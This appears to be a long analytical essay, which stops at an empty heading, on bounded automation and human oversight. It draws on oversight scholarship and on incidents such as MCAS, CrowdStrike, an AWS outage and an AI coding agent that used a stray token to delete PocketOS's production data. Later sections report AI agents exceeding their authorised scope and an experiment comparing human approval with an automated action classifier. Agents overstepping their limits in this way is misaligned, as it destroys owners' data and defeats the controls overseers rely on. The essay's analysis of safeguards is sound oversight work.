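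Green's article includes some evidence against his premise. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff overrode many of a risk-scoring algorithm's mistakes. The reason overseers fail also matters. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he told the Financial Times that the people who oversee algorithms such as Gmail's spam protection have tight schedules and many cases to review. An organisation can fix that by hiring more people, but hiring will not help if people cannot judge the cases at all. Measured approval rates give some idea of which problem is more common.

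Green would keep oversight but require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate for the task and that empirical evidence supports its proposed oversight. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Kang and colleagues propose estimating the probability that a person could have intervened in time, and these estimates would supply part of that empirical evidence.

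A hospital could learn more by planting known mistakes among the approval requests and counting how many the analysts catch. But Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators will stop trusting it. The hospital would at least have to tell its analysts that some of the mistakes were planted.

### Blame falls on the nearest person

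Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when oversight fails, the blame often falls on the person closest to the machine, even if that person had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

She begins by observing that automation spreads control among designers, managers, regulators and operators, while formal responsibility stays where it was. A US federal rule still makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although the autopilot flies it most of the time. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So when the pilot and autopilot fail together, the autopilot has still met its specification, and only the pilot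 appears to be at fault.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is her closest case to bounded automation, because the autopilot worked only under certain conditions and handed control to the pilots outside them. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot and the automatic protection against stalling disengaged. One pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever the pilots correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

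The French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's responses, training and the feedback the crew got from the aircraft. American headlines concentrated on the pilots. News reports mentioned only lower down that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish finds the same pattern after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which newspapers reported as human error. The operators had shut off the pumps cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know.

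Elish studies how the press and the public assign blame, mainly in the United States, so the idea that staff trust automation less as a result is a reasonable inference from her work, not a finding. A night analyst who expects to be blamed for disconnections that a vendor's rule triggered within a committee's limits has a motive to protect herself. She may release every machine as soon as a ward complains. But she may still think well of the software and have lost trust in her managers instead. People outside the hospital could keep trusting the technology after the same episode, because they would blame a person.

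Supporters can reply that good records protect operators, and one of Elish's cases supports them. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Blame fell on the manufacturer's software rather than the technicians. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, after months of inquiry had established the fault. The hospital's record might protect the analyst in the same way, since it names the person who authorised the software to act and the version of the rule that the software followed. A log that showed only which analyst was on duty would make her easier to blame.

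Flight 447 shows that a good record may not be enough to keep blame from centering on the operators. Investigators recovered the flight recorders and published a detailed account of the causes, but the headlines still singled out the pilots. Elish also qualifies her argument, acknowledging that moral crumple zones do not appear in every automated system, that the workers at Three Mile Island made serious mistakes, and that automation has made flying significantly safer overall.

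### People work to the record

A fuller record can also change the work it describes. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made this argument about British public services in the BBC's Reith Lectures. The public cannot judge professional work directly, so governments hold professionals to account through targets and indicators. O'Neill (2002) argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that the people who choose the indicators care more about ease of measurement and control than about measuring quality accurately. Funding depends on the results, so institutions work to the indicators. A school has a reason to pick the exam board with the easier papers, and a hospital has a reason to perform whichever operations shorten its waiting list fastest, even if other patients need treatment more urgently.

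Professionals also spend time on records that they would otherwise spend on patients or pupils, and they record much of it to protect themselves against complaints. The public sees institutions chasing targets and thinks less of them. O'Neill believes this produces "a culture of suspicion" and low morale, and may eventually make professionals cynical enough to deserve the mistrust.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, had described the same trend from the auditors' side. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999; first published 1997) argues that organisations have increasingly made their performance formal and auditable, that people expect more of audits than audits can deliver, and that audits impose their own values on the work. His argument points to a different danger from O'Neill's, because people who expect too much of an audit could place more confidence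 in it than it justifies.

If the hospital judges its security team by the share of disconnections reviewed within a day, the analysts can reach 100 per cent by opening every entry and clicking "reviewed". Finding out whether a suspicious program was really a backup tool may take an hour and adds nothing to the score, so the record could look complete even if nobody had checked.

O'Neill (2002), in *Trust*, the third of the lectures, argues that the new controls fail by their own standard. If they worked, reported trust should be recovering, but reports of mistrust grew as the controls multiplied. Defenders of accountability tend to hear such criticism as professionals complaining about the loss of a comfortable life, and O'Neill offers this argument in anticipation of that charge.

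That answer suggests that accountability has failed to raise reported trust, but the decline may have other causes. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill accepts that malpractice, corruption and incompetence account for some of it. She is also sceptical of the polls, because people who say they distrust hospitals still want their operations. She thinks people's behaviour is poor evidence of trust or distrust when they have no alternative. This applies to the hospital's patients, who have no alternative to its security software.

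Power's evidence has drawn similar criticism. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses objections that he concentrated on the United Kingdom, chose cases where the effect had occurred, and did not explain the mechanism behind it. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021) offers such a mechanism, in which keeping an audit trail makes people inclined to keep producing one. It also concludes that auditing does not inherently destroy value and may add to it.

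The argument is also somewhat weaker when a machine keeps the record, because software can log its own actions without taking time from a patient or hurting a worker's professional pride. The problem remains wherever people add to the record or let its totals guide their work, as the analysts do when they review disconnections.

O'Neill's remedy is "intelligent accountability", in which professionals would explain their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. The reporting would not be wholly standardised or endlessly detailed. In the hospital, an outside incident responder and a ward clinician could spend a day each quarter reviewing twenty disconnections with the analysts, then say publicly which ones were badly judged. O'Neill also argues that people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to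 a source and check it. The phone number of someone who can explain the disconnection therefore helps a nurse more than access to 40,000 log entries.

Both critics would keep records. *A View from Near Abroad* (O'Neill, 2005) treats accountability for public money as uncontroversial and objects to badly designed methods. Power wrote in The Independent in 1994 that fraud and waste tend to follow where strict external oversight is missing, and called for a better balance between formal audits and local, face-to-face accountability. Expert judgement is slower and more expensive than counting, and it requires the public to trust the experts. O'Neill accepts this because she thinks every system of checks eventually depends on trust in someone.

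### Limits that get in the way

A more practical argument, which has no single author, is that limits sometimes stop legitimate work, and the people on shift have to deal with the disruption. The disaster a limit guards against is rare and may never happen while they are there. If the limit interrupts them often enough, someone with the necessary access will loosen it or switch it off. The policy document stays the same, so managers and regulators go on trusting a system that no longer runs as they approved it.

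This would undo the calculation that justified the hospital's software. With the limits in force, the detector that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 per action, against 4 for manual work. Without them it is worth −12. If a share f of its actions take place with the limits off, the hospital would do better with manual work when

$$6(1 - f) - 12f < 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f > \tfrac{1}{9}$$

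Limits that are in force for eight out of nine actions barely break even, although a manager who saw them working most days would probably call them effective.

Two incidents illustrate parts of the argument. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car was a Volvo whose own safety features were disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish cites reporting that the Volvo's system would otherwise have been expected to brake and stop in time. A safeguard was missing, but Elish doesn't give Uber's reason for disabling it, so the case can't show that interruptions were to blame. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the night shift switched the process to manual control unless managers were present. This also went against what the managers intended, but she connects it with the operators' skill and status, and they had turned off the automation itself rather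 than its limits. Studies of workarounds in other workplaces provide more direct evidence.

People who loosen a limit are sometimes right. If the cap of five trips whenever the hospital updates its software, the hospital has set it badly. The best reply to the objection is therefore to make limits easy to correct through the approval process and hard to change outside it. The hospital could count how often each limit stops legitimate work, review the most disruptive limits every month, and alert the accountable manager whenever anyone loosens one. It could also let any analyst stop the software but allow only someone who is not on shift to change the limits. These measures rely on the record, so both the supporters' case and this objection depend on whether anyone compares the limits in force with the documented ones.

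### Lost trust and unwarranted trust

The critics' arguments imply opposite attitudes, often in different groups of people. Some entries below extend an author's argument to a group or test that the author does not discuss.

| Argument | Prediction | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge: lost practice | Managers trust the human backup too much | Unannounced drills in which operators take over |
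| Green: oversight people can't perform | Officials and the public trust the software too much | The share of planted mistakes that overseers catch |
| Elish: misplaced blame | Staff trust the arrangement less; the public trusts the technology too much | Staff trust before and after incidents; a comparison of blame with actual control |
| O'Neill: indicators and suspicion | The public trusts institutions less | Trust with and without new reporting duties, in comparable institutions |
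| Power: audits that promise too much | Readers of audits trust the organisation too much | Whether organisations that pass audits fail less often |
| Limits switched off | Managers and regulators trust the limits too much | A comparison of approved limits with those in force |

A survey can detect a fall in trust, but it can't show whether the fall did any harm. Suppose that about 17 per cent of the hospital's disconnections are correct, and that analysts believe half of them are. The hospital starts to publish what each investigation concluded, and the analysts' estimate drops to 20 per cent. Their confidence has fallen by 30 percentage points, but their estimate is now off by only 3 points instead of 33.

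Lost trust is therefore harmful only if the system deserved it. O'Neill explains that attitudes are easy to poll, but whether a system deserves trust is hard to measure. Untrustworthy people and institutions have to hide their faults, because an obvious deception fails. She would prefer research on whether particular forms of accountability lead to trustworthy performance. Measuring average trust across groups would not replace that research, because a board that trusts the software too much and analysts who trust it too little could produce an average that looks about right.

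Supporters and critics agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both want tested limits, competent oversight and records that someone examines. They divide on four questions of fact:

- Do the limits hold when faults, attackers or the staff themselves push against them?
- Can people carry out the oversight they are given, with the time and information they have?
- Does long use bring people's trust into line with the system's performance, or does it lead to overreliance and lost skill?
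- Do audit records let a competent outsider find out whether the system deserves trust, or do they mainly show that someone kept records?

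## Whether the limits hold

In their calculations, supporters assume that limits cap the damage in practice. Investigators and operators have described several cases in which the limits failed to do so. In one, software obeyed the limit on each action while the total harm kept growing. In others, an automatic check had the same error it was supposed to catch, individually permitted actions caused harm in combination, or software had more authority than its owner knew. More recently, AI agents have exceeded their authorised scope while carrying out a task.

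### Small steps that add up

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS lowered it by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing originally limited this movement to 0.6 degrees. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees in March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed.

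That limit applied to each activation, and MCAS had no limit on the total movement. According to the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020), each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so the movements accumulated. Pilots could move the stabiliser back with an electric switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

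Suppose the pilots move the stabiliser back by c degrees after each full command. After n rounds it is out of position by

$$n\,(2.5 - c)$$

degrees. If c is 2, ten rounds leave it 5 degrees out, which is twice what the limit appears to allow.

On 29 October 2018, false sensor data set off MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air Flight 610 before the plane crashed, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after the same kind of failure, killing 157. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so it could not check the false reading against a second one.

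Some people at Boeing had noticed the danger. In June 2016 an engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activations, which had given a test pilot trouble, were a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot who fought MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Boeing had already built a more restricted version for the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the tanker's MCAS could move the stabiliser only once per activation, had limited power to push the nose down, and used at least two sensors.

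Tests of a single MCAS activation could not show the effect of repeated activations. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had not simulated the system's full 2.5 degrees of movement or repeated false activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. An international panel also found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe MCAS's wider operating range, although Boeing says it told the FAA about the change many times.

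The invented hospital could make the same mistake with its security software. Suppose it replaces its limits on disconnections with a limit of five machines per action and another of twelve actions an hour. Each limit is low, but together they allow the software to disconnect 60 machines an hour, or 180 in three hours. Because each disconnection lasts up to four hours, as many as 240 machines (60 × 4) could be off the network at once.

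The hospital's original cap of five disconnections an hour has a milder form of this weakness. If the software disconnects five more machines each hour, 20 could be off after four hours, all on the same ward. A cumulative limit would close this gap, such as no more than ten machines disconnected at any time and no more than two on any ward.

It would also have to decide what resets the count. Suppose an analyst releases a desktop while the backup program that triggered the alarm is still running. If releasing the desktop restores the software's allowance, the software can disconnect it again a few seconds later, leaving the analyst in much the same position as the pilots.

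### A check that shares the mistake

Many operators use automated checks to stop a bad change before it reaches working machines. On 19 July 2024 such a check approved a faulty update for CrowdStrike's Falcon, security software that runs on customers' computers and watches for signs of attack. The update made more than 8 million Windows systems restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

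The update contained new detection rules but no new program code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between a definitions file, which specified 21 inputs for rules of this type, and the program on customers' computers, which supplied only 20. The automated validator checked new rules against the definitions file, so its checks were also based on 21 inputs.

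Earlier rules of this type had accepted any value for the twenty-first and last input, so the computers never needed to read it. One of the July rules required a particular value. Computers that received that rule tried to read the twenty-first input, which did not exist, and crashed.

A second check adds much less protection when it shares a source of error with the first. If two checks each miss 1 per cent of faults and their misses are unrelated, both will miss one fault in 10,000. Now let p be the share of faults that each check misses, and β the share of those misses that come from an error common to both. If p is 1 per cent and β is 10 per cent, the chance that both miss a fault is

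$$\beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2 = 0.001 + 0.000081 \approx 0.0011$$

or about eleven in 10,000. Even this small overlap makes the pair of checks eleven times worse.

The CrowdStrike case also shows how a check and a clean record can produce unwarranted trust. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* lists trust in the validator and the success of previous releases among the grounds for releasing the update. There had been four previous releases, and by the earlier calculation, four clean releases are compatible with an error rate as high as 53 per cent. Four hundred would have been little better as evidence, because releases that never used the twenty-first input could not reveal the fault.

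In response, CrowdStrike changed the program on customers' computers to check that an input exists before reading it. The company now tests every new set of rules instead of relying on a test of the first set of its type, and it lets customers choose when and where updates arrive. It also hired two outside firms to review its code.

The largest change is staged release. CrowdStrike first sends a new set of rules to a small group of computers and collects data on its effects. It then sends the rules to a larger group, or withdraws them if something goes wrong. If the first group had held 1 per cent of the affected computers, the July fault might have crashed about 80,000 of them instead of 8 million. The drawback is that the last computers to receive a rule wait longer for protection against a new attack.

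### Permitted actions that interact

Checking each action on its own can also miss a fault that appears only when several programs act at once. In October 2025, such a fault made DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the outage to the automation that maintains the service's entries in DNS, the directory computers use to turn names into network addresses.

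A program called the Planner regularly writes plans that list which addresses should answer for DynamoDB. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently so that updates can continue if one of them fails. The outage began with this sequence:

1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force, then suffered unusually long delays.
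2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor finally applied its own plan, overwriting the newer one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted this plan because it was old. The plan was also the one in force, so every address for the service disappeared.

Applying plans and deleting old ones are routine, permitted actions. The harm came from their order and timing. The deletion also stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They restored the DNS entries after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

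Other services took much longer to recover. The system that manages AWS's rented virtual computers had lost its connections to the underlying servers and tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, working equipment failed automatic health checks because its network settings had not arrived yet, and the automation took it out of service. Engineers had to switch off these removals to get the capacity back. The whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

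AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. It also said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove when health checks fail. MCAS lacked this kind of cumulative limit.

The hospital could have a similar collision. Suppose its inventory software deletes the record of any computer that has been offline for three hours, while its security software can disconnect a computer for up to four hours. If the security software disconnected a desktop by mistake for more than three hours, nobody could log in to it after it was reconnected, because the network would no longer recognise it, even though both programs had stayed within their own limits.

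Testing for such collisions gets harder as the number of programs grows. With n programs there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which makes 45 pairs for ten programs and 190 for twenty. Each pair can also interact differently depending on which program acts first and how long each one takes. The AWS fault involved two copies of the same program, a pair this count leaves out.

### More authority than the owner intended

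On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had given the agent a routine task in a staging environment, a practice copy kept separate from the live system.

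SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that the agent encountered a mismatched credential and looked for a solution on its own. It found an access token, a digital key, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds.

PocketOS had assigned the agent to the practice environment, but the token worked on everything. Crane writes in a repost of his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, that his company had created the token for routine work on internet domains and did not know it could delete data. In practice, the agent was limited by the permissions of any key it could find, so a policy that described only its assigned task would have misrepresented the risk.

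Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. This did not apply to programs that sent the same command directly, as Railway acknowledged in a post that Tom's Hardware quotes in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Another customer had lost data for the same reason on 13 April. In that customer's support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explains that the recovery period covered only deletions made through the website.

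Railway recovered PocketOS's data and extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions. The disruption still lasted more than 30 hours and effectively stopped business at some of PocketOS's clients, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Much of the public information about the agent's behaviour comes from Crane, who had reason to blame his suppliers, but Railway's statements confirm that the delay did not cover this deletion.

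### AI agents outside their authorised scope

PocketOS was an early example of a problem that drew official warnings later in 2026. On 4 August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to incidents in which advanced AI models had taken unauthorised actions during evaluations on the open internet. UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* reports that the agency also described human-like deceptive behaviour but did not discuss individual cases. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that some agents acted harmfully in tests, including by trying to insert malicious code into an open software project.

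The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses a news report of a smaller, simpler case in Australia, in which a user asked an AI assistant to reserve gym classes. The assistant booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. The agency lists ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the things that make such behaviour more likely.

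On 15 October India's national cyber response team, CERT-In, issued an advisory about AI agents that had accessed Indian computer systems beyond their authorisation. Financial Express reports that models doing research and evaluation had entered live systems and read business records, including personal data. The affected organisations had not detected the access themselves, so nobody knows how many similar cases have gone unreported.

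These accounts are less detailed than the reports on MCAS or the AWS outage. Several of the incidents happened in evaluations, where testers may give a model difficult tasks and more freedom than a hospital would. But some of these incidents affected real systems whose owners had no part in the test.

AI agents are also harder to limit than ordinary automation, because they choose their own steps and may try something that nobody has forbidden. MCAS repeated one action according to a fixed rule, so an engineer could in principle have listed everything it might do. Written instructions are a weak limit on an agent. Atul Arya, the founder of the AI company Blackstraw, told the Financial Express that "an instruction to the model is not a control".

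The NCSC drew a similar conclusion in interim advice published on 20 August. It told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or into the software that runs it as an agent, because these can fail in higher-risk uses. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it recommends running higher-risk agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with access only to what the task requires. It also recommends blocking network connections by default where possible. Each agent should have its own identity and narrow, preferably short-lived credentials. A named person should be responsible for its operation, and staff should be able to stop it immediately.

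DIGIT reports that the NCSC considers built-in safeguards a baseline and suggests adding further protection where a failure would exceed the organisation's tolerance for risk. Its examples include classifiers, which sort inputs or actions into acceptable and dangerous ones, and deterministic provers, which test whether something satisfies fixed rules. The NCSC also warns that agents may find weaknesses in the technical controls, including the sandbox. An organisation that follows this advice therefore still has to plan for a control to fail.

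### Whether better limits would have worked

Defenders of bounded automation reply that people set these limits badly and should set them better. Abdelwahab makes this argument in Railway's post about the PocketOS deletion, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The post describes a customer's loss on Railway's platform, which has since added the missing delay.

One way to test the reply is to ask what three stronger safeguards would have done. A total budget caps the combined effect of all actions. An independent safety layer can block an action without relying on the automation's data, code or credentials. A tested undo is a procedure for reversing an action, which staff have rehearsed under realistic conditions. The entries below are judgements based on the published accounts, since nobody has rerun the incidents with the safeguards in place.

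| Failure | Total budget | Independent safety layer | Tested undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | Yes, if it left the pilots enough control | Yes, by comparing two sensors | Unreliable: the pilots' correction reset MCAS |
| CrowdStrike update | Would have reduced the number of crashes | Yes, by running the new rules on a test computer | Only if crashed computers could recover by themselves |
| AWS outage | Yes, if it capped the share of addresses removed | Yes, by refusing to delete the plan in force | Would have shortened the outage |
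| PocketOS deletion | No: one action did the damage | Yes, by blocking access to live data | Yes, through delayed deletion or separate backups |
| Agents outside their scope | Would have limited the damage at best | Probably, if it controlled access from outside the model | Not for confidential records already read |

A budget works only if it measures the harm. A limit on the number of actions would not have protected PocketOS, which lost everything in one deletion, or AWS, where the removal of one plan deleted every address. PocketOS needed a budget of zero for deletions of live data, and AWS needed a limit on how much of the service any change could remove.

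A tested way to undo an automated action helps when the damage is reversible and people have time to reverse it. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing made MCAS use both sensors, limited it to one activation for each high-angle event, and made it stop while the pilots could still control the aircraft's pitch. It also added a monitor that compares the two flight computers and stops erroneous stabiliser commands.

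An independent safety layer would probably have helped in every case, but independence is hard to achieve. CrowdStrike already had a validator between its new rules and its customers, and an auditor who asked only whether a check existed would have approved it. To find the flaw, the auditor would have needed to ask why the validator used a figure of 21 inputs and whether anyone had run the rules on a computer that supplied 20.

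The defenders' reply is therefore right about most of the failures, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is, because a missing safeguard is easy to specify once an investigation has found the fault. The reply is most convincing where the company already used the safeguard elsewhere. Boeing had put a more restricted MCAS on its tanker, and Railway offered delayed deletion on its website. AWS's engineers had a harder problem, because the fault occurred only when an unusual delay in one program coincided with a clean-up by another.

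The reply can also become impossible to refute. If every failure counts as proof that someone chose the wrong limit, no incident can ever count against limits in general. To avoid this, defenders would have to say beforehand what good limits for a given system are, then check whether systems that meet the standard fail less often. The four documented failures suggest some requirements:

- the limit covers the total effect as well as each action;
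- at least one check does not share data or code with the automation;
- tests include repeated actions, delays and other programs acting at the same time;
- credentials enforce the limit, so that the software cannot exceed it by using another key;
- staff have reversed the action successfully in a rehearsal, or the software may not take it alone.

Meeting such a standard costs money and makes the automation somewhat slower. A hospital that cannot afford the expense or accept the lower speed should assume a larger loss from a mistake when it works out how accurate the software has to be.

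### Incidents without a failure rate

None of these cases shows how often limits fail, because investigators write reports about crashes and outages but not about the times a limit stopped a faulty action. AWS's automation updated DNS records frequently before October 2025, but the company's account does not give the number of successful updates. Using one case for each kind of failure also makes the kinds look equally common, which they may not be.

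Surveys do not fill the gap. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65 per cent of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident involving an agent. That is a share of companies, and the failure rate behind it depends on how much their agents did. Suppose every company's agents took N actions, each with the same independent chance e of causing an incident. Then

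$$1 - (1-e)^N = 0.65 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx \frac{1.05}{N}$$

The survey result is consistent with very different incident rates. About one action in 1,000 caused an incident if each company's agents took 1,000 actions, but only about one in a million did if they took a million. The first rate would be far more worrying in a hospital. The result also doesn't show how many of the companies had set limits, or whether those limits failed.

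Incident reports can show that a particular design is unsafe. One good account of MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, is enough to reject a limit that resets whenever someone corrects the machine. But estimating how reliable limits are in general would require operators to publish the number of automated actions, how often a limit stopped one, and how often the software got past a limit.

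A hospital could start by running faulty detection rules through its own software on a test network and counting how many machines the software disconnects before it stops. It should repeat the test with delayed messages, missing data and the inventory software running. The results would be evidence of whether the limits hold, which a year without an incident may not provide if nothing tested the limits in that time.

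## Whether people can carry the oversight

Most schemes for bounded automation rely on people to catch what gets past the limits. The first obstacle is the amount of work. Suppose a company's software takes 10,000 actions a day and sends 2 per cent of them to a person, who spends five minutes on each. The review takes

$$10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 5 \text{ minutes} = 1{,}000 \text{ minutes}$$

or almost 17 hours a day. That is more than two full shifts, with no breaks and no other duties. A single analyst working eight hours could give each action less than two and a half minutes.

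If the company doesn't hire more reviewers or send them less work, the reviewers will probably speed up. In one of the experiments described below, people took about eight seconds per decision. At that pace, the same 200 reviews take 27 minutes, and the workload looks manageable because the reviewers are barely checking anything.

The review workload is manageable at the invented hospital, where the detector flags about six desktops a day and checking them takes half an hour. The hospital's problem is that ransomware spreads while the analyst reads. The number of reviews becomes the obstacle when people oversee AI agents, which take many small steps, or work in large security operations centres.

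### Alert queues in security centres

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) examined how analysts in security centres regard the false alarms their tools produce. They concluded that more interpretable and meaningful alarms would reduce "alarm burnout" and help analysts make faster, better decisions, which suggests that the alarms are part of the problem.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that one centre's network monitoring produced 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or roughly 79,000 a day. Reading a day's alerts at one second each would take about 22 hours, so something other than human judgement has to determine which alerts a person sees.

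The global study that Mohsin and colleagues cite supports the same conclusion. Teams receive 4,484 alerts a day, look at about 1,480 and ignore the rest. At five minutes each, those 1,480 would occupy 15 analysts for a whole shift. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the ignored share the uninvestigated rate. It proposes that a centre set limits for this rate and for false alarms, and treat exceeding either limit as a sign of alert fatigue. A manager could then detect the problem before an attack reveals it.

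False alarms may not be the main complaint everywhere. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) links burnout to workload, weak support from management and false alarms, but it also cites a study by Kokulu and colleagues in which practitioners did not consider false alarms a primary issue. They objected more to managers who focused on metrics while analysts struggled with hard-to-use tools, a problem that a better detector would not fix.

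Security analysts can make good decisions without being able to explain them. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working security centre real alarms from their own systems. The employees decided correctly in 83 per cent of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. The sample is small, but if the result holds more widely, colleagues will often be unable to tell from an analyst's stated reason whether a decision was sound or lucky.

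Reviewers who are right 83 per cent of the time can also stop more harmless actions than dangerous ones if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose that 10 of the company's 200 escalated actions are dangerous and that reviewers are equally accurate on dangerous and harmless actions. They would stop about eight of the dangerous actions and about 32 harmless ones.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

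The largest test of human approval so far comes from Anthropic, an AI company that also sells an alternative to it. Anthropic's Claude Code, a tool in which an AI agent writes and runs software, can prompt the user to approve individual commands. In its "auto mode", a classifier instead checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

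Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the experiment was testing their approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

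Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

People usually call this decline approval fatigue, but it explains only a small part of the failure. If every tester had been as alert as those early in a session, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and more than 80 per cent would still have gone through. Hiring more reviewers, a remedy for the overwork that Green describes, would therefore have helped only a little.

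Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the results follow by subtraction:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the two reviewers made their mistakes independently, people would have caught 13.6 per cent of the 116 commands that auto mode missed:

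$$116 \times \frac{143}{1053} \approx 16$$

The human reviewers caught six, a shortfall that chance would rarely produce. People and software probably tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because both misclassify some dangerous commands as harmless. Adding human review of every command would have raised detection from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A human reviewer can evidently make the same errors as a machine, much as CrowdStrike's validator shared an error with its definitions file.

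The experiment has several limitations. Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial interest in fewer prompts. The testers were not protecting their own systems, so a careless approval had no consequences for them. The experiment also did not involve critical systems such as hospitals or power grids. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the results do not show how either reviewer handles less obvious ones.

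The 89 per cent means little without the number of harmless commands that auto mode blocked, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic does not give that number for this test. It does report that about 10 per cent of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block. It takes this as evidence that auto mode works without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure does not show how many of the blocks were right.

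Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode. If people choose manual approval for riskier work, it will look less safe than it is.

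### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

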